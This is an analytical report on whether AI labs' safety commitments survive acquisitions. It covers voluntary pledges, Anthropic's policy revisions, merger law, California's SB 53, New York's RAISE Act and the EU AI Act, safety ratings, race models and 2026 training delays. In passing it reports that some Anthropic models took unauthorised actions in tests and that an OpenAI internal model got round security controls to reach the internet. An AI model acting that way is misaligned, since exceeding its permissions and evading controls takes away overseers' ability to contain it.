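In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test the security of their models, protect model weights, help develop watermarks for AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The commitments were not legally binding and applied only to models more powerful than any then available, as the legal news service JD Supra noted.

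Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. More companies had joined by the French summit.

Neither set of pledges created a penalty, gave anyone the right to sue, or addressed the sale of a company that had signed.

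### How Anthropic changed its own policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees therefore can't veto a change, although they choose most of the directors. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

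Some changes eased a requirement just as it began to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic brought in a stricter level of security for its most capable models. That month it also amended a footnote so that this level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal the weights.

The largest revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Most readers had taken this as a promise to stop if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 also turned some of Anthropic's future obligations, such as protecting model weights from government hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

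Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, politicians had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it could not. He thinks rigid promises are risky because the people who write them cannot foresee what will be useful. Meeting the old policy's highest security standards in time might have meant pausing development for years. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a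 threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

They also point out that the promise to pause was always weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a worrying report.

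A buyer could make the same change with the same arguments. Any large developer can say that it would otherwise fall behind less careful competitors, and one that had just paid for a lab would have more reason to say so. Some of the new commitments would weaken even if the buyer left the text unchanged. For example, Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but that promise would be worth less if that competitor owned Anthropic.

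Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would be especially useful in a takeover, because an outsider could easily check whether the new owner had kept it.

### When obligations pass to a buyer

In a merger, the lab's obligations normally pass to the buyer, as X found when it tried to disown Twitter's duties in Australia. In an asset purchase, most of the obligations stay with the seller.

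American courts make exceptions to the asset-purchase rule if, for instance, the buyer is really the old company under a new name, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. A large firm that bought a lab's models and ran them alongside its own would rarely fall under either exception.

When a buyer only hires a lab's staff and licenses its technology, without acquiring the company, almost none of the lab's obligations pass to the buyer. The employees may still owe their old employer confidentiality, but hiring a researcher who helped write a safety framework does not bind the new employer to it.

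These rules determine who inherits an obligation, but a voluntary framework may not be an obligation. After a merger, the new owner gets both the framework and the power to rewrite it.

### Inflection AI

Inflection AI signed both sets of pledges and was split up after the first but before the second. Its chief executive, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, represented it at the White House in July 2023 (Yao, 2023, *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*). At the time, Inflection was building large models for its own chatbot, Pi.

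In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders, including Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its roughly 70 employees. It also licensed Inflection's models. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products, while Inflection got a new chief executive and turned to selling AI tools to businesses. In May Inflection signed the Seoul commitments.

Later in 2024 Inflection's new chief executive said the company was no longer trying to compete with those building the most powerful models. In 2025 the testing group METR listed twelve developers with published frameworks, including Microsoft but not Inflection. So Inflection apparently missed the Seoul deadline, but this mattered little because it had stopped building the kind of model the pledges covered.

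The people who had built Inflection's models now worked for Microsoft, which happened to have signed the same pledges. Microsoft had made its own commitments in 2023 and signed again at Seoul, and nothing in the Inflection deal is known to have required it to adopt Inflection's. If the same staff had gone to a firm that had signed neither document, the pledges would have stayed with Inflection, which no longer had the people to carry them out.

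Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it. That classification let the authority examine the deal's effect on competition but did not make Microsoft responsible for Inflection's promises.

### What can make a promise binding

**Deception law** is the most widely available tool. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them. If a buyer left a lab's framework on its website after stopping the tests it describes, the FTC could have a case. If the buyer took the framework down and announced new rules, it would probably be safe, because the law prohibits misleading consumers but doesn't stop a company from changing its policies.

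Promises about personal data are harder to change, because customers rely on them when they hand over the data. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' details and then offered them for sale. A safety framework mostly concerns models that the lab has not yet built, and the people it is meant to protect have usually given the company nothing in return. Investors might have a better claim, because shareholders in a listed lab can sue if it misled them about its safety work and they lost money as a result, but they would win compensation rather than more testing.

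**A regulator's order** is stronger. Twitter's 2022 agreement with the FTC stayed in force after the company changed owners. But regulators usually impose an order only after a company has done something wrong, so a lab with a clean record is unlikely to be under one.

A contract can turn a voluntary promise into a duty. A government or a large business customer could require a lab to follow a particular dated version of its framework, so that later edits would not weaken the obligation. It could also demand the right to end the contract if the lab changed hands. But usually only the parties, or people the contract was clearly written to benefit, can enforce it. DeepMind's agreement with Google on an ethics board was a contract too, but it was secret, and no outsider is known to have had a right to enforce it.

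**A statute** doesn't depend on anyone's bargaining power, and since 2025 the law has begun to require safety frameworks of the largest developers.

### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in early 2026 to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the description of the RAISE Act below comes from the law firm Davis Polk, and the description of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

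| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with affiliates, have revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report test results with each new model | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights |
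| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under California's law, the attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework. The law lists ten subjects it must cover, including how the company sets its thresholds and uses outside assessors, and lets the company decide how to handle each one. A new owner could weaken the framework as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

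Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to address SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as sending each risk report to the trust.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

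In California, a developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the gravest risks. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A buyer would therefore run a legal risk if it used post-merger layoffs to remove someone who had reported a danger. New York's act has no such protection.

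The EU relies partly on a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to have a safety framework and to send any changes to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. They must also give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money and computing power. The code sets no minimum for these resources, but it does cover the ones a new owner would be most tempted to cut. Meta declined to sign. If Meta bought a lab that had signed, it would still have to obey the act, but it could try to show compliance another way.

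### Do the laws follow a model to its new owner?

None of the three laws requires approval for the sale of a developer or a model. New York's comes closest, requiring a large developer to tell the state's financial regulator who owns it and to update the statement when ownership changes, or pay $1,000 a day. The law gives the regulator no power to stop a sale or attach conditions.

SB 53 has no clause on transfers, so whether it binds a buyer depends on its definitions. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a sufficiently large model. A company that bought a finished model and only sold access to it might not qualify. If the company trained the model further, the law would count the computing power from the original run towards the threshold, but it is unclear whether the seller's computing power would count as the buyer's. This gap matters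 little if the buyer is Google or Microsoft, which train such models themselves, but it could matter if the buyer were an investment fund or a company from another industry.

Being acquired can also add to a lab's duties. A lab with no revenue is exempt from the framework requirement, but if a rich firm buys its shares, the parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. After a licence-and-hire deal, the company left behind may lose most of its sales and fall below that threshold the following year. It would then no longer need a framework, even if it still owned a dangerous model.

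The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A buyer that took over a lab's business would probably be treated as the provider, but the act has no specific rule for such a sale. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

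### Has federal law overridden the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

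SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so Congress could override much of it without mentioning safety frameworks. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A lab could therefore lose some of the law's protection by joining a company with Pentagon contracts.

### What 23andMe's customers kept

The best recent example of a promise that survived a bankruptcy is the privacy statement of 23andMe, a genetic testing company. When the company filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, its most valuable asset was its data on about 15 million customers. The privacy statement allowed 23andMe to sell that data in a bankruptcy, but said that the statement would still apply to the data under a new owner.

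The chairman of the FTC wrote to the bankruptcy authorities that any buyer should expressly agree to those promises, and 23andMe required bidders to comply with its privacy policies. In May the drug company Regeneron won the auction with a $256 million offer. The court had appointed a privacy ombudsman, but more than two dozen states then sued, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's consent to sell genetic data.

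The judge allowed another round of bidding, and TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive Anne Wojcicki, beat Regeneron with a bid of $305 million. To answer the states' objections, the parties agreed that 23andMe would move the business into a new subsidiary and sell its shares to TTAM, so that the data would stay with the same legal entity. Some states, including California, still objected, but the judge approved the deal in June and it closed in July.

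TTAM agreed to keep the existing privacy policies and to let customers delete their data or withdraw from research at any time. It also promised to set up a privacy advisory board and to email customers before the sale closed. If it later sells the genetic data, the buyer must be an American organisation that accepts the same policies.

An AI lab's safety promises would start from a much weaker position than 23andMe's privacy promise. 23andMe had written that promise to apply to the data even after a sale, and state and federal officials had laws to cite when they defended it. Customers could also ask the company to delete their data, and about 1.9 million had done so by early June, which left less for a careless buyer to acquire. The public cannot withdraw anything from a model's weights in the same way.

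The judge in 23andMe's bankruptcy avoided a hard choice because the bidder with the most detailed promises also offered the most money. In a lab's bankruptcy, the highest bidder might promise less on safety than its rivals. A lab could adopt similar terms now by writing into its licences and customer contracts that anyone who acquires its models must follow a stated set of safety rules. A bankruptcy court might still let a buyer take the models without those contracts, so the rules would be most likely to survive if a regulator or a major customer insisted on them before the sale.

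### Which promises survive

The table applies ordinary American rules and, in the last column, SB 53. Particular contracts, orders and court rulings could change the result.

| Form of absorption | Voluntary framework or pledge | Contract term | Regulator's order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger or purchase of shares | Passes, but the new owner can rewrite it | Usually survives | Usually survives | Still applies; the parent's revenue now counts |
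| Purchase of assets | Lapses unless the buyer adopts it | Survives only if the buyer takes on the contract | Depends on whether the order covers successors | Applies if the buyer is itself a frontier developer |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Stays with the lab, which may lack the staff to keep it | Stays with the lab | Stays with the lab | Applies to each company separately; the lab may fall below the revenue threshold |
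| Rescue by a strategic investor | Stays, but the investor may press for changes | Survives | Survives | Still applies; the investor's revenue counts if it gains control |
| Sale in bankruptcy | Lapses unless the sale order preserves it | Survives only if the buyer takes on the contract | Uncertain; the regulator may have to object in court | Applies if the buyer is itself a frontier developer |

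## Would a larger parent's resources make up for lost independence?

A buyer could drop most of a lab's promises and still give its safety researchers more money and computing power than they had before. Whether they would achieve more depends on how much the buyer adds and how often anyone acts on their findings.

### What a parent adds and takes away

A parent with a profitable business can keep paying for research through a bad year, as Google did for DeepMind. The researchers can run larger experiments and may get to study stronger models than their old lab could build. When they find a better safeguard, the parent can put it into products that far more people use.

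A small lab with no revenue would gain most from a larger parent's resources. Anthropic would gain much less, because it already builds some of the strongest models and has cash for at least two years. A parent would mainly protect it against a long slump.

Independence lets a lab set its own priorities. In 2026, after some of its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work. A subsidiary's managers might want to do the same, but the parent company could refuse to let product teams stop developing features. It could also overrule a decision to hold back a model.

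An independent lab can also speak to lawmakers in its own name. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of several AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta signed it even though they work for large firms. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies within hours. A lab owned by Google would probably have to clear such an endorsement with Google's lobbying department. But Anthropic and OpenAI have their own commercial interests in AI law, so their advice isn't impartial either.

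### A break-even test

A simple formula shows how large a parent's budget would have to be to make up for lost influence. Let a lab's safety output be its budget times the share it spends on safety. The effect of that output then depends on how likely a finding is to change a decision, such as how the lab trains a model or when it launches one:

effect = budget × share spent on safety × chance that a finding changes a decision

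A takeover increases the effect only if the budget grows by more than the other two numbers shrink:

new budget ÷ old budget > (old share × old chance) ÷ (new share × new chance)

The table shows the AI budget a parent would need to match a hypothetical lab that has a budget of $10 billion, spends 10 per cent of it on safety, and acts on 30 per cent of its safety findings. All the numbers are made up.

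| After the sale | Share spent on safety | Chance a finding changes a decision | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% | 30% | $10 billion |
| Parent halves the share | 5% | 30% | $20 billion |
| Parent acts on half as many findings | 10% | 15% | $20 billion |
| Both | 5% | 15% | $40 billion |
| Parent halves the share and acts on a third as many findings | 5% | 10% | $60 billion |
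| Parent ignores the team | Any | 0% | No budget is enough |

A parent could triple spending on safety, but the work would have only half its previous effect if the chance that anyone acted on a finding fell from 30 to 5 per cent.

The formula's assumption that twice the money produces twice the findings favors the parent, because research usually has diminishing returns. If output grew only with the square root of safety spending, the parent in the fourth row would need $80 billion instead of $40 billion.

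It is also unfair to the parent, because it ignores how many people each decision affects. If the parent's products had four times as many users, the parent in the fourth row would match the lab with the original $10 billion. Adjusting for the number of users makes sense for a filter that stops fraud or harassment, but less so for work on models that could cause a catastrophe, because a single uncontrolled model might cause one even if it had few customers.

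A lab's findings can also change decisions at other companies. A lab that publishes a method may influence any developer that reads the paper, and a parent that delays or blocks the paper makes this less likely.

Developers don't publish the figures needed to run this test on a real takeover. Even an independent lab's stated share can be misleading, since OpenAI's superalignment team received far less computing power than the company had promised. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor verify it. In their illustrative breakdown, 64 per cent goes to research that makes models more capable, 4 per cent to other research, including safety, and another 4 per cent to filters that screen for misuse. Outsiders could use audited figures like these to check whether a new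 owner had cut the safety team's share, but they would still need records of what managers did with the team's findings.

### Do independent labs get better safety ratings?

Outside ratings offer a rougher comparison. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gave xAI its failing grade. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades into a score, with a C worth 2 and a B worth 3.

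| Developer | Part of a larger firm? | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | No | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes, since February 2026 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

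Companies without a parent have both the two highest scores and the two lowest. The five independent developers average 1.32 and the four that belong to larger firms average 1.21, a trivial gap compared with the differences within each group. The gap widens if DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, is counted as part of a larger firm. The averages are then 1.54 for independent developers and 1.06 for the others.

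Anthropic's lead could come from its founding purpose, its structure or its staff, and we can't tell which from a sample with only one clearly safety-focused lab. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The reviewers also worried about who controls releases at both companies. They recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

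The ratings also allow a crude comparison of xAI before and after its sale to SpaceX. xAI fell from a D to an F, but this is weak evidence against the merger because DeepSeek, which had not been sold, fell from a D to an F too, and OpenAI and Z.ai also slipped. The institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use since the winter, and the safety incidents indicator was bound to count against xAI after the Grok image scandal.

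Some of the index's weaknesses particularly affect comparisons between owners. One indicator covers company structure and mandate, so an independent lab with a formal commitment to safety may score higher because of the same feature whose effects the comparison is meant to measure. Other indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the reviewers knew less about them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

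A second rating using a different method produced a similar order at the top. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies on how well they managed risk. Anthropic got 35 per cent and OpenAI 33, ahead of Meta on 22 and Google DeepMind on 20. xAI, which Musk had not yet sold to SpaceX, came last with 18.

Counts of safety papers are less helpful. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found into nine kinds of research. They found few or no papers on three subjects: training models to misbehave so that researchers can study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designs that are safe from the start. They did not expect companies' incentives to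 work on these subjects to grow much.

That finding suggests that commercial incentives shape safety research at companies with and without parents. But a paper count gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, and it leaves out work that a company uses internally and never publishes. DeepMind's later embargo on some papers could lower its count even if its research didn't change. A fair comparison should also account for each company's size, since a large firm can publish more papers while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

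### Would fewer rivals mean more caution?

Absorption could weaken one lab's safety work and still make the whole field safer, if the remaining labs rush less because they have fewer competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of this idea.

In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus caution wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

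A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it values a rival's safe victory as much as its own.

Suppose no team knows how able any team is, including itself. With n teams, each chooses:

s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

Teams with more rivals are less cautious because a team bears the risk of its own recklessness only if it wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so a team's extra caution rarely affects the outcome. But cutting corners still improves its chance of getting ahead as much as it would with fewer rivals.

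If each team knows its own ability but not the others', it chooses:

s = own ability ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1))

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Abilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Each knows its own, e = 0.5 | Each knows its own, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 39% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 38% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 40% |

Adding rivals clearly makes disaster more likely when enmity is 0.5, but adding a third team makes it slightly less likely when enmity is 0.1. At that lower level, teams have little reason to neglect safety, and with three of them the winner is more likely to be a very able team that can be careful and still win. Teams are also more cautious when μ is higher, because ability then varies more and skill decides the race more often than risk-taking does.

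It also matters which companies merge. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team can be as cautious as its lead over the second team allows:

s = lead ÷ e

Suppose three labs have abilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and e is 0.5. The leader's caution is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader buys the second lab and its own ability stays the same, its lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20 per cent. But if the second lab buys the third and its ability rises to 0.75, the leader's caution falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. Both purchases reduce the number of labs from three to two.

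Google buying Anthropic would resemble the first case only if no other company were close behind. But OpenAI is close behind, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a larger company that had fallen behind bought a struggling lab to catch up, the result would be closer to the second case.

*Pacing the Frontier* supports the model's main assumption when it says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The model's other assumptions are less realistic. Real companies can share a market instead of winning or losing everything, and a company that loses the race can still release a dangerous AI system. The teams in the model also differ only in ability, whereas a safety-focused lab is supposed to be more cautious than its rivals at any given speed. Removing that lab could reduce safety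 by more than removing an average competitor would improve it.

A takeover may not reduce the number of competitors for long, either, since acquired staff often leave to found companies of their own.

Fewer companies could at least agree on a slowdown more easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Two labs with the same owner could slow down together without an agreement between companies. But that owner would also have more power over the technology, which worried DeepMind's leaders when they sought independence from Google.

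### What rivals copy

The race model leaves out any benefit a company might get from being careful. Amodei argues that this benefit is real and a main reason for Anthropic to exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other developers adopt published safety methods and match responsible practices to avoid losing staff or customers.

His main example is recruitment. When candidates say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This works only if Anthropic is an independent employer. If Google bought Anthropic, a researcher who preferred Anthropic's practices to Google DeepMind's could no longer turn down Google to work for Anthropic.

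There is some evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, including their adoption of safety frameworks after Anthropic introduced its own. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Amodei compared to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. By November some evaluators had started work, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

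Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger level, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. In an earlier edition, it reported that a few motivated companies had adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. Copying therefore seems to work best among companies that already compete for the same researchers and customers.

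Amodei also concedes that leading the field makes a company's example more influential but speeds the field up. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, days before the company's shares began trading. If these critics are right, an independent Anthropic may have sped up the field enough to outweigh the benefit of its example.

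### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

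Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. That suggests investors did not see the delay as a serious threat to profits, though rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking also circulated that weekend.

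OpenAI, which has no parent either, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that slowing down would help competitors gain on them. These decisions show that independent labs can restrain themselves, but two cases are too few to show that a subsidiary could not do the same.

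The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most progress would continue because Anthropic's researchers would go on improving their methods during the delay.

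Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It found that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

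| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months, to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
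| 15 per cent cap on computing power for making models more capable | About a year, to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

In September, Amodei wrote that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Even if developers keep to the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress, as the estimates assume, only the cap on computing power comes close to adding that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

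Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", and they would be for a lab that leads its nearest rival by three months, because it would lose almost half of that lead. But the same delay can do little to slow the field, because the lab's rivals keep going. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a worried lab might still refuse to stop on its own. It might think AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it stays in front, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to make disaster more likely. Any competitor with the same confidence in itself could reach the same conclusion.

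All the estimates in the table come from one group's forecasting work, so they are not independent. The AI Futures Project also has a position to defend, since Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its estimate of two to three days measures only time. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards, so six weeks of security work might matter far more than the delay itself. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether there had been any real delay, because Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage. Employee-like access for outside evaluators could help answer that question.

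If a parent had overruled the delay and the estimate is right, dangerous AI would have arrived only a few days sooner. Losing the transfer of more than 100 people to safety and security work, and any influence the decision had on competitors, would have mattered more. That influence is hard to see so far. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence, but OpenAI had delayed its own training two months earlier, for its own reasons. A rival delaying a model without first having an incident would be better evidence of copying.
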